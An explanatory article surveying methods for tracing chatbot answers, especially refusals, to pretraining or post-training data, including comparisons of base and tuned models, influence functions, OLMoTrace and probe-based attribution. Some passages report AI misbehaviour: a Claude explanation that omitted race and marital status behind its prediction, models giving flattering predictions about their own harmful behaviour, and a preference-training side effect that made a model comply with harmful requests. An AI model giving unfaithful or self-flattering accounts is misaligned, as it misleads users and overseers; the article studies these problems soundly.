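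Developers could avoid this by repeating the calculation at every token of the reply, but they would then need a rule for combining hundreds or thousands of scores. Measuring only before the first token is a more serious problem for models that reason at length before answering. In the math experiments by Wang and colleagues, the Olmo-3-7B base model's responses averaged 6,700 tokens when they started with the most effective opening. A measurement taken before the first of those tokens could miss almost everything that led to the final answer.

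The effect of language would also make a notice unfair. If a developer set a threshold using English prompts, a Swahili speaker might often read that an answer came mainly from pretraining just because the question was in Swahili. A separate threshold for each language could help, but the developer would have to set them again for every new model because the order of the languages differs between models.

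Computing time is a smaller obstacle, because the calculation takes about as long as running the model on the prompt twice, which is much less than generating a long answer takes. But the calculation requires the exact base model, so a business that only rents access to a commercial model couldn't compute the score.

There appears to be little follow-up work. Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, extended the method to models that classify images, but did not repeat the original experiments. They fine-tuned these models on many pictures of some categories and very few of others, such as hundreds of pictures of one food and five of a similar-looking food. The fine-tuned models were poor at recognizing the rare categories, sometimes worse than before fine-tuning. They recovered some of this ability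 when the prompt described the categories in different words from those used in training.

TuCo helped to explain why. The researchers found that a changed description lowered the average TuCo score in all sixteen fine-tuned models they measured, and for 86% of the images. When they gradually reduced the fine-tuning component to zero, the share of rare foods that the models recognized rose from 67.9% to 89.2%, and the share of rare aircraft rose from 34.3% to 77.7%. The advantage of the changed description also disappeared. This is good evidence that fine-tuning caused the errors, and it is encouraging that an independent group used the method successfully.

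But the score fell by a similar amount for the common categories, where the models had no such problem. Someone looking at the score for one image could not have known whether fine-tuning had helped or hurt. Removing the component and using the correct labels revealed the cause, but a chatbot developer usually doesn't have such labels.

### Comparing the models word by word

Other researchers compare the tokens that the two models would choose. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had tuned models answer 1,000 requests, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the tuned model's choice. This method is cruder than the log ratio, but its results are easy to interpret. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its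 top three in 92.2%.

The tokens that ranked lower were mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Factual words usually stayed the same. In one answer about a dog breed, for instance, the base model also favored "Chihuahua" and the details about the dog's weight and length. The models differed most at the start of a reply. Lin and colleagues concluded that post-training mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that most of the knowledge comes from pretraining. As evidence, they gave a base model a system prompt and three example answers, and it answered about as well as some tuned models.

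*The Imitation Game* (2026) used the same method on models trained for math and reasoning. It found that 78.9% of positions were unchanged and 5.5% of the tokens were outside the base model's top three. It concluded that supervised fine-tuning shifts words more broadly than reinforcement learning does.

A display that highlights the words post-training made more likely would be easy to build from these results, but the number of highlighted words would be a poor measure of how much post-training mattered. The first words can determine whether the user gets an answer or a refusal, so the display might show a refusal as about 90% unchanged even though the user got it only because of post-training.

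*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested how much a few words can matter. It compared a base model with 32 billion weights to two versions trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers measured the difference between the models' whole probability distributions at each position, rather than using ranks. The tuned model's distribution was almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions for one version and more than 83% for the other.

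The team then swapped tokens between the models. While the base model solved problems from a difficult high school math competition, they replaced some of its tokens with choices from the first reinforcement-learning version, but only where the two models clearly disagreed. About 38 replacements per response, under 4% of the tokens, raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the tuned version. In the other direction, replacing about 29 of the tuned version's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to 8%. The second reinforcement-learning version was stronger, and the base model needed about 280 replacements to match it.

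These experiments go further than counting changed words because they show that the words on which the models disagree cause most of the difference in accuracy. They also show how hard it would be to explain a single answer. The replacement words were mostly plausible and often meant nearly the same as the originals, so a reader looking at the highlighted words would not see why they mattered. "The" was among the most frequent tokens where the models disagreed, yet they agreed on most uses of it. Where they disagreed, the tuned model's top choice was usually among the base model's top three, which supports the view that this kind of training mostly selects among words the base model already ranks highly.

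Wang and colleagues found an even more concentrated effect in Olmo-3-7B, where reinforcement learning raised the probability of one helpful opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The Qwen team also found the largest average differences at the start, but it found others scattered throughout the responses and a small rise near the end. The two studies used different models and training methods, so a developer could not assume that checking the first few words is always enough.

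Comparisons with a base model can also go wrong when the tuned model was not made from that base model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counted the tokens that a base model favored more strongly than a tuned model did. It found 45 at the start of responses to harmful prompts and 30 for harmless ones, mostly formatting and punctuation. However, the base model was Llama 3.1, and the tuned model was the chat version of Llama 3, an earlier release. Some of the differences may therefore come from changes Meta made between releases rather than from post-training.

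### Looking for what changed inside

Model diffing means searching two versions of a model for internal differences. One approach is to train an additional network that breaks both models' hidden states into thousands of features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable topic or behavior. Some features are active in both models, while others are active only in the tuned model and may have been added by post-training. Research of this kind found that under 1% of features were specific to a tuned model, and that these often had to do with refusal.

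A list of active features would be more useful than a percentage for investigating a disputed refusal. An investigator might see that a feature for dangerous chemicals was active when the model refused a question about cleaning an oven, and that the base model had no such feature. That would at least suggest which training data to examine.

Still, researchers could not tell from the list which stage mattered most. Post-training can make a model rely more on a feature it already had, so a refusal without any new features could be the result of post-training. The additional network might also have missed a feature that the base model had. And an active feature may have had no effect on the answer, which researchers can check only by changing the feature and running the model again.

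*Represented but misread* used a more direct test, moving internal states from one model to another. The researchers asked models whether a human or an AI had written a text. The base version of Apertus could tell to some extent, scoring 0.43 where 0 is about chance, but after supervised fine-tuning it scored −0.04. Damage to the way the model represents the text doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the tuned model still did no better than chance when it received the base model's internal states for the text. When it received the base model's states for the question that followed the text, its score rose to 0.41. Moving the tuned model's question states into the base model lowered the base model's score.

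So the model still had the information about the text, and fine-tuning had changed how it used that information to answer the question. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern, though with a smaller effect to explain. For this one behavior, the experiment gives much more convincing evidence of what post-training did than a score could. But it needed many texts and a question with known answers, and researchers would have to design a new experiment for each kind of behavior.

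### Refusals in both models

Users would most want an explanation for refusals, and several studies have compared refusals in base and tuned models. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that chat versions refused far more harmful requests than base models did, while both refused only 3% of harmless ones, so the base models were not just refusing at random. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three base models on another set of harmful requests. Llama 3 8B refused 48%, Qwen 2.5 7B 35%, and Mistral 7B 16%. These rates differ so much that a general figure for base models could not replace a test of the particular model.

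Whether a base model refuses a request also depends on how its reply begins. Wang and colleagues gave the Olmo-3-7B base model several fixed openings and tested it on 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. One opening led the model to refuse many requests of both kinds, while another led it to refuse more selectively, much like the tuned versions. Two openings that looked nearly the same led to harmful answers in 0.2% and 42.4% of the unsafe cases. Both made the model's internal states more similar to those for the machine-written reasoning in its training data, so this similarity did not predict whether the model would refuse.

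An internal signal for refusal could be more stable than the wording of refusals. Researchers can compute this signal by comparing a model's hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. The result is a direction, a pattern of numbers that separates refusing from complying. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, adding a chat model's direction to its base model's hidden states made the base model refuse, so the base model must already have been able to use the signal. However, Du and colleagues found that post-training changes the direction.

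Yu and colleagues searched three base models for the neurons responsible for refusals. In each model, they found a set, under 1% of those searched, that could produce refusals on its own. They then tracked this set in Llama 3 8B through safety training. Neighboring checkpoints shared 98% of the set at the start, but only 78% after twenty checkpoints. At first glance, tracking this overlap seems to show post-training taking over a refusal that began in pretraining.

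However, the set was not unique. When the researchers repeated the search from scratch on one checkpoint, the sets they found overlapped by only 26% on average, though each produced refusals. The search also selected neurons because they could produce refusals, which doesn't prove that the model normally relies on them. If a developer reported that post-training had changed 20% of a model's refusal neurons, another search of the same model could give a different figure.

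"I can't help with that" can mean that a model is unable to do something, such as open a file the user forgot to attach, or that it treats the request as one it should not help with. Many of LLaMA 1's and Pythia's refusals of harmful requests were of the first kind. A test that counts refusal phrases would not distinguish these from safety refusals. Lin and colleagues found that "cannot" was one of the words that post-training most often made more likely, but the word alone doesn't show which meaning applies.

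Whether a model refused because it couldn't carry out a request or because the request looked harmful may matter more to users than which training stage produced the refusal. Someone who forgot an attachment needs to add it, while someone whose request looked dangerous may need to explain its purpose. To test whether a model represents the two cases differently, researchers would need harmless requests that it can't carry out and harmful requests that it easily could. They could then check whether the same features or directions are active in both. If the difference were clear, a notice could report the kind of refusal without saying which training stage produced it.

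### Could a measure classify single responses?

To judge whether a classifier is reliable, a developer needs cases where the right answer is known. For most responses, nobody knows whether pretraining or post-training mattered more, and there may be no right answer because the definitions conflict. TuCo's AUCs were measured on easier questions, such as whether a prompt was a chat or a web page, so a high AUC doesn't mean that the score identifies the main origin of an answer.

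Even on the easier questions, a measure with a good AUC can be wrong about many individual cases. Suppose a developer uses TuCo to flag replies in which safety training failed, which happens in 1% of replies. With an AUC of about 0.87, a typical threshold would catch 80% of these failures and wrongly flag 20% of the other replies. Out of 10,000 replies, the developer would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 1,980, so only about 4% of the flags would be right. Nuti and colleagues stress that TuCo is a tool for analysis and not a detector.

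A simpler approach is to give the same request to both models 100 times and count the refusals. If the tuned model refuses every time and the base model never does, post-training almost certainly caused the difference. With no refusals in 100 tries, the base model's true refusal rate is probably below 3%. The developer should repeat the test with several prompt formats, since removing the chat format can change even a tuned model's behavior. If the result stays the same, it would be reasonable to include it in an investigator's file. If the base model refuses 95 times out of 100, the developer can fairly say that the base model would probably have refused too.

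If the base model refuses a request 48% of the time and the tuned model refuses it 96% of the time, we can't tell from these rates whether a particular user's refusal depended on post-training. The results for base models suggest that there would be many such intermediate cases.

Internal measures might one day do better, and researchers could test this by building small models whose training they fully control. They could include refusals only in pretraining for one model, only in post-training for another, and in both for a third, then check whether TuCo or a list of features distinguishes the models' answers. A measure that failed to distinguish the first two models would not be ready for a commercial chatbot. The third model would be a further test even for a measure that succeeded, because either stage alone would have been enough to produce its refusals.

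## Tracing an answer back to training documents

A comparison with the base model can suggest that post-training caused a refusal. A developer who wants to correct the refusal also needs to know which training examples were responsible. Methods that try to find these examples are called training data attribution. They could also indicate which training stage an answer came from, since every example belongs to a known stage.

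### Influence functions

Retraining a model without one example would show directly whether that example mattered to the answer. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call this the gold standard. However, retraining requires a full training run for each example. Influence functions, a technique from classical statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model.

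The estimate starts from a much smaller change, in which one example counts very slightly less during training. Calculus gives the resulting shift in the model's final weights and the effect of that shift on the answer. Scaling this up to a complete removal gives

drop in log p(answer) ≈ (1/N) · g_answer · H⁻¹ · g_example

N is the number of training examples. Each g is a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how the model's error on a text changes when that weight changes. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the example also made the answer more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply error across the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the example's effect on the weights where a change would raise that error most.

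Suppose a model has two weights and 1,000 training examples. The gradient is (2, 1) for the answer "I can't help with that" and (3, −2) for a training dialogue that contains a refusal. If H is 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second, dividing the dialogue's gradient by H gives (3, −0.5). Multiplying this by the answer's gradient gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 0.5 = 5.5, and dividing by the 1,000 examples gives 0.0055. Without this dialogue, the model would therefore be about half a percent less likely to give that answer.

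In a real model, the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. With 7 billion weights, it has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store. The calculation also needs a gradient for every training example, and each gradient has 7 billion numbers. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and replace the Hessian with a simpler approximation, which makes the results less accurate.

Even the full formula is an approximation, because it assumes that training has found the best weights for one fixed dataset. A chatbot is trained in several stages with different data and objectives, and Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *DEBUGLM* that influence estimates can become unstable under these conditions. This is a serious weakness because the method would have to compare stages.

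Berdoz and colleagues reversed the calculation by training one copy of a model slightly toward an answer and another slightly away from it, then looking for the training passages on which the two copies differed most. Their models used the old GPT-2 design and learned from only 230 million tokens of Wikipedia or 2 million tokens of literature, which made it practical to check some results by retraining. For four generated literary passages, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked training passages and trained the model again from scratch. Removing these passages made the model worse at predicting the generated text than removing the passages that other methods ranked highest. This is good evidence that the method finds passages that matter, but the method has to go through the whole training set again for every answer.

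A test that needed less computation gave a more surprising result. The researchers trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the answer changed in either direction. On Wikipedia text, the passage found by BM25, a standard keyword search, changed it by 159% on average. The new method's choice changed it by 134%, and a random passage by 2%. A simplified version of TrackStar, a well-known gradient method, chose passages that changed it by only 4%. Keyword search was much less successful with literary style. With 20 passages, it changed the probability by 104%, compared with 471% for the new method and 43% for random passages. So shared words can be a much better guide to where a model learned a fact than to where it learned a writing style.

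Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, applied TrackStar to Olmo 3 7B and found the scores of single documents too noisy to show which kinds of text supported which abilities. Grouping the documents into 576 combinations of format and topic made these links clearer. When Riedl made the model forget highly ranked topics, such as literature for social reasoning, its score on the matching test fell more than when it forgot a random selection of documents. Averages over thousands of documents can help a developer understand an ability, but they do not explain an individual answer.

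### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

Searching for identical text takes little enough computation to cover an entire modern training set. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and displays the documents that contain them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the OLMo models, offers the tool on its public test site. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, of which about 4,575 billion come from pretraining, 34 billion from mid-training and 1.6 billion from post-training.

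For each token of the answer, the software finds the longest stretch of text starting there that also occurs in the training data. A stretch has to begin and end with whole words and stay within one sentence, and the software drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or unusual. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens in the answer, or about 23 for an answer of typical length.

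For each remaining stretch, the software retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents to keep the screen readable. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents by how well they match the user's question and the answer combined, and gives the more relevant ones stronger colors.

The search is fast because it uses an index of the training data built in advance. The index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a piece of the answer, the software looks up where that piece would belong in the list and checks the two neighboring entries. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on average. It ran on a single server with no graphics processors but 40 terabytes of fast disk space.

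The documents were only moderately relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, a human expert's ratings averaged 1.90 for the top document and 1.43 for the top five. Liu and colleagues then improved the settings using ratings from GPT-4o, which mostly matched the expert's but were slightly stricter. Under the final settings, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 1.82 for the top document and 1.50 for the top five.

OLMoTrace helped Ai2 correct a mistake. Liu (2025) explains in *Going beyond open data* that the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. The tool found the false date in post-training examples, and Ai2 removed statements about knowledge cutoffs from the post-training data of the 32-billion-weight model. The text match could identify post-training as the likely source because the date was specific and conflicted with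 what Ai2 knew about the pretraining data.

Ai2 has since connected the tool to newer models. According to *Olmo 3*, users of the test site can trace answers from Olmo 3-Think 32B, a model that writes out its reasoning first. Willison (2025), a software developer, tried this in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* by asking for a short professional biography of himself. The model's answer included the false claim that he worked at Anthropic. One of the matching documents was about a different person and shared only the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" with the answer. That match may help explain why the answer sounded like a biography, but it doesn't show where the false claim came from.

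### Why a match does not show the cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. A model that gives the year Seattle's Space Needle opened may have learned it from hundreds of pages with different wording, in which case removing the one page that matches would not change the answer. The tool also can't find a document that taught the model the same fact in other words.

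Refusals are particularly hard to trace in this way. "I can't help with that" is so short that OLMoTrace would keep only one stretch of text, probably the whole sentence. If thousands of documents contained it, the user would see ten of them, chosen at random. Post-training data is such a small part of the total that half of the sentence's occurrences would come from it only if the sentence were about 2,900 times as frequent there as in the rest of the data. The documents shown could therefore come mostly from pretraining even if the model had learned to refuse from its post-training dialogues.

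### Following one phrase through every stage

A fairer comparison counts how often a phrase occurs per billion tokens in each stage and checks when the model starts to use it. Šekrst did both for chatbots' denials of having feelings or consciousness. The study covers two small Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. It follows the smaller Pythia model and OLMo 2 through 66 pretraining checkpoints, then OLMo 2 through three post-training checkpoints, taken after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning.

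Šekrst gave all the models the same 40 test items, except for eight that suited only the tuned models, and collected about 90,000 continuations. Ten items were statements such as "I am conscious", each presented in five ways. One version was a plain question, another was a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question, and a third opened with a statement that the model had no inner life.

Instead of counting the exact sentence "I am not conscious", Šekrst counted the stock phrases that such denials use, along with some ordinary sentences for comparison:

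| Phrase | The Pile (Pythia pretraining) | Dolma (close to OLMo 2 pretraining) | OLMo 2 SFT data | OLMo 2 preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have personal opinions | 0 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

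*Occurrences per billion tokens. The preference data includes both the preferred and the rejected answers.*

Relative to the amount of text, the phrase "I am an AI" is more than 700 times as frequent in the SFT data as in Dolma. But the raw counts could easily mislead a user of a text search. The phrase occurs 1,795 times in Dolma and only 731 times in the two post-training datasets together, so about seven in ten random matches would come from pretraining.

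Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to learn the denials during pretraining, because its web text includes conversations with chatbots. The base model learned to write about chatbots that talk about themselves, but it did not usually answer that way itself. Of the 765 times it wrote in the first person as an AI, 74% occurred when it was continuing a story about a chatbot.

One test item was the unfinished sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have". Among six possible endings, the base model gave "access" a probability of 96% and "feelings" 0.1%, much as one would expect from ordinary English. SFT raised "feelings" to 25%. Šekrst presented this item as plain text at every stage, so a change of format can't explain the increase.

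After SFT, DPO hardly changed the probability of "feelings", but it cut the share of plain questions to which the model answered yes from 25.2% to 12.4%. So the wording of the denials came mostly from SFT, while DPO made the model less likely to claim an inner life. A notice that named only one stage would leave out part of the explanation, even for this unusually well-documented behavior.

But when Šekrst told the same model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, the final version said it was conscious in 19 of 25 replies, compared with 3 of 25 after SFT. Post-training had made both denials and claims of consciousness more common, depending on the question.

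Removing the chat format undid much of the effect. With its usual format, the final model spoke as an AI in the first person in 33.8% of its continuations. Without the format, it did so in 5.2%, compared with 1.8% for the base model. It also claimed an inner life in answer to 32.4% of plain questions, up from 8.0% with the format and close to the base model's 30.0%. Plain text is unfamiliar input for a chat model, so these results don't isolate the effect of training. But they show that a behavior learned in post-training may appear only when the prompt looks like a chat. A training-stage signal would therefore have to refer to the answer in its actual format, not just describe the model's weights.

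This is the most complete published example of tracing a behavior through the stages of training, but it depended on favorable conditions. The phrases were almost unique to chatbots, and the models were small and open. The frequencies also differed by a factor of thousands, so any difference between Dolma and OLMo 2's actual training text would hardly matter.

### When a model's statement counts as evidence

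Šekrst traced the phrases to decide whether a model's statements about itself are evidence for what they claim, and set two conditions for counting them as evidence. One is the reference condition, which requires "I" to refer to the system that produces the statement. In the base models, "I" usually refers to a human speaker or a fictional character. Its referent is less clear in the tuned model, but that model's account of itself changes with the request. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by a river or a jog through a park.

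The causation condition requires that the reported state helped produce the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining isn't evidence of today's weather, because the weather did not cause the recording to play. In preference training, annotators choose between answers without being able to observe any inner state of the model, so they would make the same choices whatever that state was. Šekrst therefore argues that trained denials of consciousness are no better evidence than trained claims of it. The argument leaves open whether some inner state also contributes to the answer, since knowing where a phrase came from doesn't rule out other causes.

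"I can't help with that" is also a statement by a model about itself. A search might show that the sentence came from the SFT dialogues, but it would not show whether the model was unable to do the task.

### Finding the examples behind a harmful change

A developer who knows that a behavior appeared between two checkpoints can search only the data used between them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this for OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Nobody had planted this behavior for the experiment, which makes it a more realistic test than most.

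The researchers collected 150 requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. For each request, they ran both responses through the SFT model and subtracted the internal state for the refusal from that for the harmful answer. The average of these differences, called a probe, represents the change in behavior.

The researchers then calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected responses in all 378,000 DPO examples. They ranked the examples by how closely these differences matched the probe's direction. In one of the highest-ranked examples, a user asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The preferred response contains the poem, and the rejected one is a refusal.

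Goodfire then tested the ranking by changing the data and repeating the DPO training. Removing the top 30,000 examples reduced harmful responses by 63% on 120 separate prompts, without lowering scores in math, following instructions or answering harmless requests. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those examples reduced harmful responses by 78% but made math scores slightly worse. This suggests that many of the examples had reversed labels and that the change was an accident.

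The DPO responses came from 20 language models, and leaving out data from the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84%. As in Riedl's study, grouping the data was useful. It can also be more practical, because a developer can drop one supplier of training text more easily than review thousands of examples.

Ranking the whole dataset with an existing probe cost about $30 in computing time. A gradient method cost about $320, and asking GPT-5-mini to rate the examples cost about $500. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the researchers removed only the smallest number of examples, so the probe's advantage depends on discarding a lot of data.

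These results are causal evidence because the researchers changed the data and observed the effect, but they measured that effect as an average over many prompts. For a single harmful answer from the original model, the ranking would give a set of likely contributors without showing that the answer depended on any one of them.

In September 2026, Ai2 described a follow-up in which Goodfire predicted the effects of preference data on Olmo 3 before a full training run. Preference training had improved the model's general abilities but made it more likely to answer harmful requests presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual preference pairs in which the preferred response complied with the request. It also found that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Developers would be unlikely to test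 for that, so the method can find unexpected side effects as well as explain known ones.

### Tracing the effects of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to trace because the model writes much of its training text during training. A developer gives the model a problem, collects several attempts and adjusts the weights according to their rewards. Each training step stores the attempts only temporarily, so they can be searched later only if the developer kept copies. A search of the published problems alone would miss them.

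Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, estimate the influence of each attempt while training is still going on. Their method is based on TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by adding up gradient products at saved checkpoints:

score(example) = Σ over checkpoints of learning rate × (g_example · g_target)

Shu and colleagues score each attempt using only the model's current state and a set of solutions that people prefer. A positive score means learning from the attempt should move the model toward those solutions. They discard attempts with negative scores and give more weight to those with high scores. On a set of school math problems, five models trained this way scored about 6 to 13 percentage points higher on exact match than with the standard algorithm.

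The improvement suggests that the scores contain useful information about which attempts help. But a score estimates an attempt's effect on a fixed set of solutions, not on an answer the finished model gives a user months later. To trace that answer, a developer would need the saved attempts, the checkpoints from the same period and a new round of gradient calculations.

### Training a model to name its sources

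Mo and colleagues instead train the model to tag its answer with the dataset it came from. Each training example appears twice, once as an ordinary request and response, and once with a special marker at the start of the request and the dataset's tag at the end of the response. A developer can later add the marker to a request to get the tag, which ordinary users never see.

They tested this with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B in two stages of training. The first was instruction tuning on four datasets, covering medical questions, common misconceptions, safety and invented authors. The second was reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. On new questions from the same datasets, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time on average, compared with 57% to 58% for keyword search.

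However, a small separate classifier trained to guess the dataset was right about 98% of the time without access to the inside of the main model, which shows that the datasets were easy to tell apart. A tag could therefore be correct because the model recognized the topic, even if other data had shaped the answer. The researchers reduced the possible clues by having the models answer some questions with a single letter. Methods that matched the text of the answers then failed badly, while the tags stayed mostly accurate, but the models could still see the question and might have recognized the topic from it.

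Questions about the invented authors have answers with a known source, because a model can't have learned about these authors anywhere else. Mo and colleagues wrote new questions that combined facts from different training examples, and the models gave the right tag every time, so the tags probably don't depend on exact wording. But the models could still be choosing tags by the subject of the question rather than the source of the answer, since only one dataset mentioned these authors.

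In another test, each question needed information from two tagged sources. For more than 99% of the questions, both correct tags appeared at least once in ten sampled responses, but the models' answers were right only 30% and 21% of the time. The tags were often correct even when the answer was wrong, which again suggests that they may mainly reflect what the question is about.

A more convincing experiment would use two datasets that answer the same questions differently, and check whether the tag changes with the answer. Putting one dataset in pretraining and the other in post-training would directly test whether the tag shows which stage an answer came from. Mo and colleagues have not done this. Both of their stages came after pretraining, so no tag covered the web text the base models had learned from. They also point out that nobody can add the tags to a finished model, and that someone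 could deliberately train a model to name false sources.

### What is possible while the user waits

Text search, source tags and comparisons of internal states, such as TuCo, are all fast enough to accompany an answer. A developer could also count common refusal phrases in each stage's training data ahead of time and look up the counts when a phrase appears. The developer could then accurately report in a notice that "as an AI language model" is thousands of times as frequent in the post-training data as in the pretraining data. The notice would describe the origin of the wording and should not be presented as the reason for the refusal.

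Finding the responsible examples takes an investigation afterward. Goodfire's ranking took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and then the researchers had to retrain the model to confirm the examples mattered. That effort is reasonable for a fault that affects many users. To trace a single disputed answer, the developer would first have to find enough similar requests to measure the behavior, and the result would apply to the whole group of requests.

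Nearly all of this requires access to the training data, but the data doesn't have to be public. OLMoTrace would work for any company that kept a searchable copy of its training data. Showing users the matching documents could expose private information or copyrighted text, so a company might prefer to report only the training stage and the number of matches, but then outsiders couldn't check the report.

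With open data, researchers can repeat the search, change the examples and retrain the model. Ai2 continues to publish what this requires. On November 30, 2026, it announced Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights each, along with checkpoints from throughout their training. Researchers can start from a checkpoint and test a different training recipe.

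## Asking the model why it answered as it did

A user who gets the reply "I can't help with that" can ask why. The model might answer that the request involved someone else's password and that it has to protect people's privacy. It writes this explanation token by token, just as it wrote the refusal. Some traces of the earlier calculation remain in its internal states, but the explanation doesn't have to be based on them. A model trained on thousands of explanations for refusals could write a convincing one without using those traces.

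### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds reasonable to a reader, and faithful if it names what determined the answer. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. It adds that Turpin and colleagues later found plausible reasoning that omitted what had influenced the answer.

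*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year and cited the person's occupation as the main reason. The researchers then changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced, but kept the occupation the same. The model reversed its prediction, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Someone who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

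In most tests of faithfulness, researchers change one possible cause, keep everything else the same, and check whether the change in the answer fits the explanation. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) does the reverse by supplying the fact the model said was missing. A chatbot that refuses because the user hasn't shown that they own the account should become more willing to help once the user has shown this.

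Training can make explanations more faithful. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-weight model Qwen 3 to explain how its answer would change without a particular part of the prompt. In the refusal task, that part was a system prompt giving the user a role, such as fiction writer or kindergarten teacher. The target explanations were based on the model's behavior before this training, which changed some of that behavior. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time for questions with a hint, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. So the model had learned more than a fixed set of explanations, though the result is weakest for refusals.

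The effect appeared only when the training also kept the model's behavior close to the original. For the questions with hints, the researchers also moved internal states from one prompt to another. Changes that affected the answer usually affected the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This correlation is good evidence that the answer and the explanation partly used the same internal information.

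A model trained this way could tell an airline passenger whether it would have answered without the airline's instruction. The passenger, unlike the airline, can't test this by deleting the instruction.

### Does a model know itself or just AI in general?

A chatbot could also explain a refusal correctly just because it knows why chatbots usually refuse. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this possibility on models from six developers, using nine sets of behavioral tests. They asked each model to predict its own behavior, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with what it did.

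| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
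| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the behavior perfectly, and 0 that they did not track it at all. Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI in general, and the most advanced models predicted their own behavior no better than the smaller ones did. Similarity between models does not explain these results. In tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the model, so there was plenty for a model to predict about itself in particular.

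The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that the answers became more flattering. For harmful behaviors, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar asked for predictions, not explanations of past answers, so the results don't rule out that a model can explain a particular refusal. But a developer using such explanations as a provenance signal would need to show that they are better than another model's guess.

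### Describing habits learned in training

Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe what fine-tuning did to them. Betley and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) confirmed that models can describe such habits but found that the ability is specific to each domain. The prompts did not mention the habit, so the information must have come from the models' weights. This kind of self-report is therefore the closest to a training-stage signal.

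Other researchers train models to give such descriptions. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach, and *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to larger models and more varied habits. Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and gave each a known habit, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, that made each copy describe its own habit. The adapter also works on copies that were not used to train it.

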